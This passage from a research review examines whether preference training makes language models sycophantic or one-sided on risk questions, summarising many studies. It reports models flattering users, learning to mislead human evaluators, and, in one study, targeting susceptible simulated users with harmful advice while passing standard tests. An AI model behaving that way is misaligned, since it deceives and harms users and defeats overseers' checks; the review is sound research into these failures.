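Feedback sycophancy is the measure closest to a risk question, because it includes cases where the model becomes more negative to match the user's view. In one example, the user asked Claude 2 to comment on an argument that the sun looks white from space because its light contains all the visible colours. When the user said they liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong. When the user said they disliked it, Claude 2 denied that sunlight contains a true mix of all visible wavelengths. All five assistants in the study, from Anthropic,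 OpenAI and Meta, made their comments more positive or more negative to match the user's stated opinion. The comparison with risk questions is imperfect, though, because someone who asks about caffeine's dangers hasn't stated an opinion.

The researchers also noticed that the models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier stages of training probably contributed. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 openly available checkpoints from five model families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every checkpoint that had been trained further. That further training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as on preferences, so the difference does not by itself show that ratings caused the behaviour.

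### A taste for reasoning and nuance

The PRISM dataset has more detailed ratings than a choice between two answers. Its 1,394 participants, from 74 countries, talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose. They scored each of up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the model they had scored highest. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyses 7,960 of these conversations, all in English. The researchers ran the answers through Perspective API, a Google classifier for online comments that estimates how likely a text is to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or toxicity.

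Reasoning and nuance predicted high ratings best. The classifier counts a comment as nuanced if it brings in several points of view to give a full picture, or adds useful detail or context, which comes close to the definition of a balanced answer. The two qualities overlapped so much that the researchers multiplied them into one. An answer certain to have both had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving the top score as an answer certain to lack them. (The paper puts the gain at 18% for each ten-point rise in the classifier's estimate, by taking a straight tenth of the full effect; compounding makes it about 11%.)

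The effect was strongest where a preference for one's own side should be easiest to see. The odds ratio was about 2.2 in conversations on any topic, 3.7 in conversations about the participant's values, and 4.3 in conversations about something the participant considered controversial. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for one-sided answers. But it doesn't cleanly measure balance, because a long, specific list of caffeine's dangers might count as well reasoned and detailed while omitting every reassuring fact. Length was also not among the predictors, so some of the effect attributed to reasoning and nuance may be due to length.

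Preferences also varied with what participants wanted from the AI and what they wrote to it. Participants who wanted an AI to reflect their own values gave more weight to curiosity than others did, and less to reasoning and nuance. Those who wrote toxic prompts rated toxic answers higher than other participants did. Of the results here, this comes closest to the idea that people reward an answer for matching their question. These participants penalised toxic answers less than others did, but may still have rated them below civil ones. The reason could also be innocent, since someone who asks for an insulting limerick is asking for a rude answer.

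The toxicity results also show how much depends on how a developer stores the ratings. More toxic answers received lower scores on average, but they were more likely to rank first in their group. The second effect appeared only in conversations about controversial topics and barely passed the researchers' threshold for evidence. A reward model trained only on which answer came first could learn to favour toxic answers, even though their full scores were lower on average. An answer listing caffeine's worst effects might divide raters in a similar way.

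In PRISM, people rate answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect produces more sycophancy. PRISM can't test this because it has no second group rating the same answers to prompts they didn't write. It does show that people rating answers to their own prompts can still strongly prefer nuance on average.

### Hedges and direct answers

Much of the balance in an answer about risk comes from small qualifications such as "most healthy adults", "usually" and "rare". Even a rater who enjoys nuance might be impatient with these. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that training on Anthropic's comparisons increased overconfidence, and later work on the same data found a preference that could explain the increase.

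That work is *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven collections of comparisons. Earlier studies chose their features in advance, while this one derived them from the data. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data into a few recurring components, on these differences. It learned 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept the descriptions that matched the feature on pairs set aside for checking. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's win rate, with length held constant.

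The table gives some of the features that bear on hedging and emphasis.

| Comparisons | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
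| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on individual preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits critique | +12 |

Raters dislike evasive answers. In Anthropic's data, the feature for uncertainty covers answers that express confusion or avoid the question, which few people would defend. PRISM's participants also marked down evasion, as well as assistants that took sides. On this evidence, raters would mark down "it depends" but not "a few cups a day are safe for most healthy adults".

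Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on Anthropic's comparisons may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, instead of learning to answer when it can, as intended. In an answer about caffeine, that would remove "usually" and "rare" along with the waffle, leaving a list of effects with no indication of how often they occur.

They found a related hazard in Community Alignment, a dataset in which one model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to reflect diverse values. Mentioning environmental sustainability cut an answer's win rate by 34 points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Reading the examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model might still apply the penalty to questions where sustainability matters. In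 the same way, raters who rightly mark down an irrelevant paragraph on caffeine and athletic performance could teach a reward model to penalise any reassuring sentence in an answer about danger.

A small part of the training data can strongly affect how a reward model scores unsafe answers. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, refusing a request cut a model's win rate by 31 points, often because voters preferred an answer with toxic content. Researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons that showed this preference most strongly and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 8.9% (below the 25% expected from guessing) to 46.2%, with no loss in its other abilities.

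### Emphasis on harm

One feature in the study comes close to testing the fourth link in the claim. For 10,000 random comparisons from each of five collections, a language model marked which answer took the more critical stance, emphasising harms and negative consequences. Such answers did better on Reddit but worse in Community Alignment, which fits the preference for optimism found in that collection.

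The two datasets differ in nearly every way. A Reddit comparison pairs two comments written by people, and the preferred one has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Most of the voters are onlookers, and the comments often advise a stranger. Community Alignment's raters were told to talk about values, and they judged a model's answers in conversations they had started themselves. It would be rash to attribute the opposite signs to any one of these differences, but the signs do at least rule out a general human taste for hearing about harm that would show up in every set of ratings.

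These findings give little evidence about whether raters favour harmful information when a question asks for it. Movva and colleagues describe the critical feature as the opposite of sycophantic, which makes sense when a user has shared a plan and hopes for praise. But when a user asks what is wrong with caffeine, emphasising harm is agreeable. An average over all questions mixes the two situations. If raters liked an emphasis on harm in answers about dangers and disliked it in answers about benefits, the average could be positive, negative or zero, depending on which questions were more common.

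The method learns its features from the difference between the two answers, without the question, so it was not designed to pick out preferences that depend on the question. The researchers left the question out because adding it did not help predict the raters' choices, and they suspect that answers usually reveal what was asked. Even so, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features average 0.67 at predicting choices, compared with 0.77 for a reward model given the question and both full answers. Preferences that reverse from one question to another could explain part of that gap.

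### When the reward model departs from its raters

A reward model can score answers poorly even when human raters judge them sensibly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other keeps traces of the rewriting itself from affecting the result. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

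Four reward models then scored the same pairs, and three proprietary language models judged them directly. Averaged over all the features, their choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. On average, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and the choice), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

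The training data partly explains this. In 2,500 of the comparisons behind these reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Answers with technical terms may often have been better answers. When jargon was added to an otherwise unchanged text, the reward models favoured it but people did not. A slight imbalance in the comparisons can therefore become a strong preference in a reward model, one that raters would reject if asked directly. Raters had chosen answers with list formatting more often, 65.5% of the time, and the reward models favoured lists roughly as much as human judges did.

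Vagueness is the feature most relevant to risk questions. The study defines it as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, and illustrates it with a question about the benefits of regular exercise. The vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. The specific answer explains how exercise reduces visceral fat and thereby lowers the risk of diabetes. The one-sided caffeine answer is vague in the same way, but it lists hazards instead of benefits. If reward models favour this kind of breadth, they may favour the list of dangers even when human raters would have picked the balanced answer. This is an inference, since the questions used to test vagueness came almost entirely from research on language technology rather than from people worried about their health.

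The pattern for sycophancy was different. The test questions expressed an opinion, as in "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the more flattering answer about half the time. The reward models did so at a similar rate, but disagreed with people on about 40% of individual pairs. The language models acting as judges, the kind of judges that AI feedback relies on, chose the more flattering answer in 75–85% of cases.

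As a fix, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and rewrote the losing answer so that it did. They then trained the reward model further on comparisons between the original winner and the rewritten loser, with some ordinary comparisons mixed in. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

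The result for sycophancy worsened slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, as did the result for list formatting. The reward models had favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, and training on the new comparisons moved them further from the human rate. With only 100 pairs per feature, a rise of four points is weak evidence of harm. It does show a problem with the measure, which counts a reward model as miscalibrated if it favours flattery less often than people do. The same problem would arise for risk questions if raters preferred the one-sided answer. Training on comparisons in which that answer loses might improve the assistant, but the measure would still count the change as a departure from human judgement.

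### The best word and the worst word

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, which varied the question from positive to negative. The researchers gave ten public reward models the positive prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. One of the smaller models scored "LOVE" near the top, at 4.6, and "massacres" near the bottom, at −9.3.

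On this prompt, the reward models' scores were more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. With a negative prompt, this imbalance reversed. The researchers compare the reversal to framing effects in people, whose judgements shift with the wording of a choice.

The result concerns sensitivity and doesn't show that reward models give negative answers extra credit when the question is negative. A negative word is in any case the right answer to a request for the worst thing. If the pattern extends to whole answers, the score of an answer to "What are the dangers of caffeine?" would depend a good deal on how it describes the dangers and less on how it describes their limits. Because optimisation follows differences in score, it would then mainly change the description of the dangers, making it more vivid or more precise, whichever the reward model scores higher,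 and do little to change the sentence about most healthy adults.

It is uncertain whether the single-word results extend to ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues found similar asymmetries in longer sequences, but they produced these by searching for high-scoring strings of tokens, which are not ordinary answers either. Movva and colleagues doubt that the single-word results carry over to natural prompts. The ten reward models also ranked words quite differently from one another, even those from the same developer, so a result for risk questions from one reward model would need to be repeated on others.

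### Looking for ratings of risk questions

None of these studies shows whether raters prefer one-sided answers when a question asks about risks. To test this, researchers would have to select the questions about risks, mark which answer in each pair states how large and how certain the risk is, and check which answer raters preferred. Repeating the analysis on questions about benefits would show whether any preference depends on what the question asks or is a preference for bad news in general.

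Existing datasets may contain too few pairs of answers suitable for testing whether raters prefer balance. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure, and a choice between two equally one-sided answers can't show a preference for balance. They found that the usual method of collecting answers, sampling models with a lot of randomness, mostly produces differences in style, tone and willingness to answer. The method used for Community Alignment, asking one model for deliberately different answers, produced more variation in content. For a question about caffeine, this method could give every rater a balanced and a one-sided answer of similar length and polish.

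A rater's state might also affect which answer they choose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes this hypothesis and an audit design to test it, but reports no findings on risk questions. A developer could test the hypothesis on such questions by asking raters how worried they are about caffeine before showing them the two answers, then checking whether worried raters choose differently from calm ones. If they do, the overall rate at which raters prefer the one-sided answer would depend on how many worried people the developer recruited.

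## Training experiments: what changes when a model is optimised for ratings

A reward model that favours one-sided answers does harm only when someone uses it to train an assistant. The best-of-N test by Shapira and colleagues only selected among finished answers, so it can't show how training changes a model's behaviour. Several groups have now compared the same model before and after training, mostly using small models whose developers publish a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage. The groups disagree about how much the preference stage matters.

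### Repeating the user's opinions

In 2022, Perez and colleagues wrote an influential test of whether models agree with users' opinions. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. A neutral model would side with the user half the time. According to Yao and colleagues, the 2022 study found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

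Follow-up work in 2023 gave conflicting accounts of where the tendency to agree with users came from. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave the same tasks to Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. Larger models agreed with the user more, and instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example answers and needs no ratings, increased agreement further. A blogger known as nostalgebraist reran the language-research questions on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the pretrained ones, while the later, instruction-tuned ones clearly agreed with the user.

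In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the opinion test at each training stage of three open models. The preference stage used DPO or a closely related method. The table gives the percentage of answers that sided with the user.

| Model | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
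| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Preference training did not change SmolLM3's score, but it raised OLMo 3's by 2.2 points and Tülu 3's by 7.2. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers also tested pushback on mathematical and medical answers, and advice on personal dilemmas. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 points.

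One part of the advice test, which measures whether a model accepts or challenges the premise of a loaded statement, comes close to a risk question. The pretrained models already accepted most premises, and later training changed this little for most of them. Yao and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale when they put a sentence naming a wrong option before a multiple-choice question. Even "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any option, made B more likely in every model, and its effect was at least half that of a claim that a specialist professor had chosen B. Similarly, a question that mentions dangers may make a model more likely to answer with dangers, even before it is trained on ratings.

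The flat averages in Yang and colleagues' results don't rule out large changes on particular questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 lines of open models through 741 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint a short account of a moral situation, such as a person baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, then wrote a verdict on the model's behalf and had the user dispute it. In most lines, the models already gave way before post-training began. Between the pretrained and released versions, the extra chance of giving way under pressure typically changed by about 11 percentage points, rising in some lines and falling in others.

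Huang and Cai tried to predict which accounts each of six released models would give way on under pressure, after allowing for verdicts that the model dropped without any pressure. Using the pretrained checkpoint as a predictor removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, while using the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85–98%. A model can therefore become more pliable on some questions and less on others during post-training, even if its average pliability holds steady. Risk questions could be among those that change.

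### The same answers with the labels reversed

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3 7B than Yang and colleagues found in the same model. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning on examples and 32% of the time after DPO. On Yang and colleagues' pushback test, DPO raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The rebuttals in that test escalated to citing sources, so the model may already have been giving in so often that DPO could add little.

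About half of OLMo 3's preference data consisted of pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The larger model's answers are usually better, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training rewarded the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were identical in the two runs, so the labels must have caused the difference.

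The pairs contained almost no visible sycophancy. Only 4% of the full dataset was longer conversations, and the researchers found no example of a model giving in to a mistaken objection. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often, roughly 6% of the time. When just one of the two endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer in only 10.6% of cases. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a tracing method ranked as most responsible for the increase in sycophancy made little difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. The model seems to have learned a difference between the two sources that is too small to see in any one pair.

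A developer could therefore check the comparisons, find that raters did not favour one-sided answers about caffeine, and still end up with a more one-sided model. Audits of preferred answers, like those by Movva and colleagues, may miss this kind of trait.

Blank and colleagues' experiment also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that example answers gave models far more exposure to sycophancy than preference data did. Yang and colleagues located a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly the training texts activated it. Example answers and preference data activated it to a similar degree, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference pairs. However, preference training works on the difference between two answers, and the swapped labels in Blank and colleagues' experiment show that the same amount of text can push a model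 in either direction. By Yang and colleagues' own measure, preferred answers were more sycophantic than rejected ones in all three model families.

Preference training can make a model more or less likely to give way, depending on the data. In Blank and colleagues' test, Tülu 3's preference stage slightly lowered the rate at which the model gave way. When they replaced the answers in the preference data with new ones from the large and small Qwen models, preference training more than doubled the rate.

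Human raters played almost no part in training these models. A GPT model judged Tülu 3's response pairs and many of OLMo 3's, and the Qwen recipe needed no judge. Yang and colleagues suggest that human preferences may be less responsible than developers' choice of training data, but experiments on these models can't test that suggestion. Ratings may also have influenced these models indirectly because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of the example data came from leading models that had themselves undergone preference training.

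### Training on human comparisons

In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2025), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used about 100,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B, all older models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on the answers that raters had preferred, then trained one copy of each result with DPO and another by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

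When asked whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements, the models said yes less than 40% of the time before training and more than 80% afterwards. Their accuracy on 817 questions testing truthfulness fell by an average of 25%. However, they seemed to improve at ethics, failing to condemn an immoral act 38–40% of the time after training, compared with 57% before.

Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the stereotype result. A tendency to say yes would also explain the ethics result. Those questions asked whether an act was against human morality, and all 983 acts were immoral, so the right answer was always yes. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore look more prejudiced on the stereotype test and more ethical on the ethics test.

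Fine-tuning accounted for more of the changes in prejudice and truthfulness than the later stage did. Ratings could still have contributed to the fine-tuning changes in this experiment, because raters had chosen the answers used for fine-tuning.

The two stages can also have opposite effects, as small changes in toxicity illustrate. An automatic classifier classified 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, and toxicity rose slightly. DPO and reinforcement learning then pushed the models away from the rejected answers, and toxicity fell again, though both changes were within the margin of error. To find the source of such effects, Li and colleagues adapted a technique that estimates how much each training example contributed to each trait.

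The same could happen with caffeine. Suppose a model answers one-sidedly 40% of the time, and that 60% of the answers raters preferred and 70% of those they rejected are one-sided. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers would make it more one-sided. Training it on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers would then tend to make it less so. Anyone who measured only the second stage would wrongly conclude that training on ratings had made the model less one-sided overall.

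Raters can also approve of answers they should reject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports 150 hours of tests in which people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF with widely accepted reward signals. People were worse at spotting errors in the answers the model gave after RLHF. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers as right rose by 24% on questions about a text and by 18% on programming tasks. A one-sided answer about caffeine should be even harder to catch, because it contains no error to find.

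### When different users reward different answers

Most of these experiments pool all preferences into one signal, but members of the public want different things from an assistant. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would learn to tell such users apart. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model toward the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated. They then repeated the process with the updated model. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method designed for single ratings like these.

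The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble:

- users who wanted to talk through a personal problem, such as a temptation to return to drugs
- users who wanted a booking, when the booking system had failed
- users deciding whether to do something harmful for the first time
- users who asked political questions

In the political setting, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question alone and learned to agree with it strongly. One user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary to change society, and the trained model praised Stalin's use of force.

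In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from the conversational context and behaved properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who is trying to quit smoking and asks, "Should I smoke?" The model strongly advises most users against it, but tells a susceptible user that smoking can be good for mental health and that they can always quit later.

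This matters more for the claim about risk questions than a rise in average sycophancy would. A model can learn from ratings which users prefer which content, and the question "What are the dangers of caffeine?" is a clue to what the asker will rate highly. If people who ask that question approve of long lists of hazards, and people who ask about benefits approve of praise, one model can learn to give both groups what they like, even if the ratings don't favour negative content overall.

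In the published examples, however, the harmful answers are too reassuring. In one, a simulated transplant patient asks whether it is safe to miss one dose of the drug that stops the body rejecting the new organ. The trained model plays down the risk because the user wants permission to skip the dose. Many people who ask about caffeine may also hope to hear that their third cup is fine. If so, training on their ratings would make answers to risk questions less negative.

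Experiments with simulated users can't show how common such preferences are among real users. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback, which is plausible. They also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the change. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to identify and filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

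### Flatter summaries and rosier forecasts

Other research suggests that preference training makes models less negative, or at least less emotional. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles with a clear emotional tone. They scored the sentiment of each summary with an automatic classifier. The variance of the scores was 0.210 before preference training. Reinforcement learning lowered it to between 0.184 and 0.073, depending on the settings, and DPO lowered it to between 0.168 and 0.141. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the preference-trained model's versions more neutral. Before preference training, the model might call a situation "deeply concerning"; afterwards, it tended to state the facts flatly.

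Krasitskii and colleagues' main explanation for the flatter summaries, the KL penalty, is doubtful. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which here was the more emotional model, so a heavier penalty should have preserved more of the emotion. They report the reverse, with variance falling by 12% under the lightest penalty, 42% under the middle one and 65% under the heaviest. Until someone explains this, the study is better evidence that summaries became flatter than of why they did. The fall in variance also doesn't show whether the summaries lost gloom or enthusiasm.

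*Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured something closer to optimism, by giving models the opening of a real conversation and asking for the probability of a given outcome. In one example, where Wikipedia editors were arguing over whether a section belonged in an article, GPT-4 put the chance of a personal attack at 25%, and one occurred. For negative outcomes such as personal attacks, unhappy negotiators and refusals to give to charity, GPT-4's estimates were about 11 percentage points too low on average, and Llama-2-chat 70B's were about 6 points too low. Over all outcomes, including neutral and happy ones, both models' estimates were only about 1 point too low.

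Sicilia and colleagues suggest that RLHF may cause this bias, because annotators presumably dislike unpleasant predictions. This is a guess, since they did not test either model as it was before RLHF. The smaller chat models also did not consistently show the same bias.

RLHF could make answers about danger more negative even if it pushes models away from negative content in general. Suppose raters find alarming answers unpleasant, which lowers the score of those answers by 0.1 relative to calm ones on every question. Suppose raters also prefer answers that give the side the question asks for, which adds 0.4 to an alarming answer's score when the question is about dangers and subtracts 0.4 when it is about benefits. With these invented numbers, the reweighting formula gives the following shares at β = 3.

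| Type of question | Share of all questions | Alarming answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | 10% | 40% | 62% |
| Benefits | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Anything else | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| All questions | 100% | 21% | 19% |

Averaged over all questions, the model's answers would be slightly less alarming after training, but its answers to a worried coffee drinker asking about dangers would be much more alarming. This happens only if raters' preference for answers that match the question is stronger than their general dislike of alarming answers. If the dislike were stronger, answers about dangers would also become less alarming.

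A statement can also be negative in content but neutral in tone. "Caffeine can cause seizures and death" contains none of the emotional language that Krasitskii and colleagues saw disappear from summaries, and a classifier trained on opinions might score it as fairly neutral. A model could therefore stop using phrases like "deeply concerning" and still list more hazards than before.

### An experiment for risk questions

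None of these experiments tests the same model on matched risk and benefit questions at successive stages of training. The closest may be an anonymous 2026 study, described by Huang and Cai, that followed OLMo 2 through training. It found that leading questions drew persistently different responses on particular items, even after accounting for the model's responses to neutral wording.

A direct test could use OLMo 3, whose developers have released its checkpoints and training data. For each of a hundred or more topics, from caffeine to nuclear power, researchers would write one question about dangers, one about benefits and one neutral question, such as "What should I know about caffeine?" Each checkpoint would answer every question many times. The pretrained model would need a plain question-and-answer prompt, as in Yang and colleagues' work.

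Judges who don't know which checkpoint wrote an answer would record the share of sentences about harm and whether the answer is balanced, by standards that specialists had set beforehand. The main result would be

change in gap = (D − B) after training − (D − B) before training

where D is the share of harm in answers about dangers and B the share in answers about benefits. Answers to the neutral question would show whether the model had become gloomier or sunnier in general. A continuous measure is safer here than a count of answers that cross some line. Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models hold their answers more firmly, so a model can change its answer less often while giving the user's claim as much weight as before.

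Tracking released checkpoints would show when the gap grows but not whether human ratings are the cause, because OLMo 3's preference data came from models. For that, researchers would need to take the fine-tuned checkpoint and train four copies of it on one set of human comparisons:

1. with DPO, using the raters' actual choices
2. with DPO, after swapping every preferred and rejected answer
3. with DPO, after assigning the labels at random
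4. with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone

If ratings cause the excess, the gap should widen in the first copy, narrow in the second and change much less in the third. The fourth would show how much of the excess comes from imitating answers that raters liked and how much from contrasting them with answers that raters rejected. If the gap is already wide in the fine-tuned checkpoint and none of the copies changes it much, the excess comes from an earlier stage, either the example answers or the pretraining text. The researchers should report results by topic as well as on average, because Huang and Cai found that an average can hide a great deal.

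A useful follow-up would repeat the first run without any comparisons about risks or benefits. Blank and colleagues' model learned to give way to objections even though its training data contained no examples of this, so a habit of giving one-sided answers about danger might also come from ratings of recipes and cover letters. If so, a developer could not remove the habit just by carefully correcting the ratings on health questions.

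## Paired-question tests: do answers turn negative when the question asks about risk?

Nobody seems to have compared answers to risk questions before and after training on ratings, but several groups have asked fully trained models opposite versions of the same question. These tests can show whether the wording of a question changes the answer, but not which stage of training caused the change. Many of the tests are about medicine, where the evidence on a treatment is the same whether a patient asks if it is safe or dangerous.

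### Opposite questions about the same trials

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 6,614 pairs of questions that a patient might ask. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both now have successors. The researchers took a treatment and a condition from each of 368 reviews of clinical trials by Cochrane, which is known for its rigorous summaries of medical evidence. They put these into templates with a positive and a negative version, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Other templates mention cost, a relative's experience or a doctor's opinion. In one pair, based on a review of caffeine for asthma, one question asks whether scientific studies show that caffeine is good for asthma, and the other asks whether they show that it is harmful.

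For both versions of a question, each model received the same abstracts of the trials in the review, about five on average, and wrote a 150-word answer citing them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each answer by the effect it reported for the treatment on a medical outcome, compared with a placebo or standard care: higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Two answers agreed if they received the same label.

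A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers also sampled two answers to each positive question. Those answers agreed 76.2% of the time, while answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time. All eight models showed a drop, and with this many pairs, it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 4-point drop is small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency, since asking the same question twice produced conflicting verdicts in about 24% of pairs.

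The drop in agreement was larger in four-turn conversations. In the positive version, the user asks how effective the treatment is, reports a friend's good experience and positive testimonials, asks the model to confirm that the treatment is safe, and thanks it for recommending the treatment. In the negative version, the friend had no success, the treatment sounds dangerous, and the user thanks the model for discouraging it. Answers in opposite conversations agreed 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for repeats of the positive version. For single questions, the figures were 72.4% and 75.4%. The gap generally widened as the conversation went on, except with GPT-5.1. By the last turn, the user is thanking the model for advice it may never have given, so this part of the test measures yielding to pressure as much as sensitivity to wording.

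### What a fall in agreement leaves open

A fall in agreement between answers to positive and negative questions doesn't show which way the answers changed, so it can't establish that negative questions received negative answers. Suppose that 86% of answers to positive questions conclude that a treatment works and 14% that the evidence is uncertain. Two such answers agree about 76% of the time. Agreement between answers to opposite questions falls to about 72% if negative wording moves six answers in every hundred from "works" to "uncertain", and by about as much if it moves four or five in every hundred from "works" to "doesn't work".

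Negative wording could even make the answers more positive. If only 14% of answers to positive questions concluded that the treatment works, and negative wording raised that to 20%, agreement would again be about 72%. Yun and colleagues report how often the verdicts differed but not in which direction. They call the conflicting pairs contradictory, which is a strong word for a pair where one answer reports a benefit and the other reports uncertain evidence.

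The paper's appendix on judging shows another problem with the safety template. The researchers generated the judge's question from each review's main outcome, whatever the patient had asked. In their worked example, which concerns the rheumatoid arthritis drug golimumab, the judge's question is whether more patients reach a standard level of improvement on the drug than on a placebo. So when a patient asks "Is golimumab dangerous for rheumatoid arthritis?", the judge looks at what the answer implies about benefit. Two answers would agree if both implied that the drug works, even if one described every infection in the trials and the other described none.

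All the templates showed some effect, and the largest was for the pair "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Yun and colleagues suggest that these questions require more weighing of the evidence. The effect may also be larger because they ask about much the same thing as the judge's question, so a change in the answer is more likely to change the verdict.

The judge also makes mistakes. It was right 66.7% of the time on a related and probably harder test, and nobody systematically checked its verdicts against human readers' verdicts. If its errors are random, they lower agreement in both conditions and make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

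### Questions that name an answer

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, used questions with known answers so that the direction of any change would be visible. They tested nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on cases from law, finance and medicine, and kept the facts of each case fixed. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and doesn't know which office to name. Legal experts classified this as a question about courts. Some versions of the prompt name that category ("Is this a courts question?"), while others name a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?").

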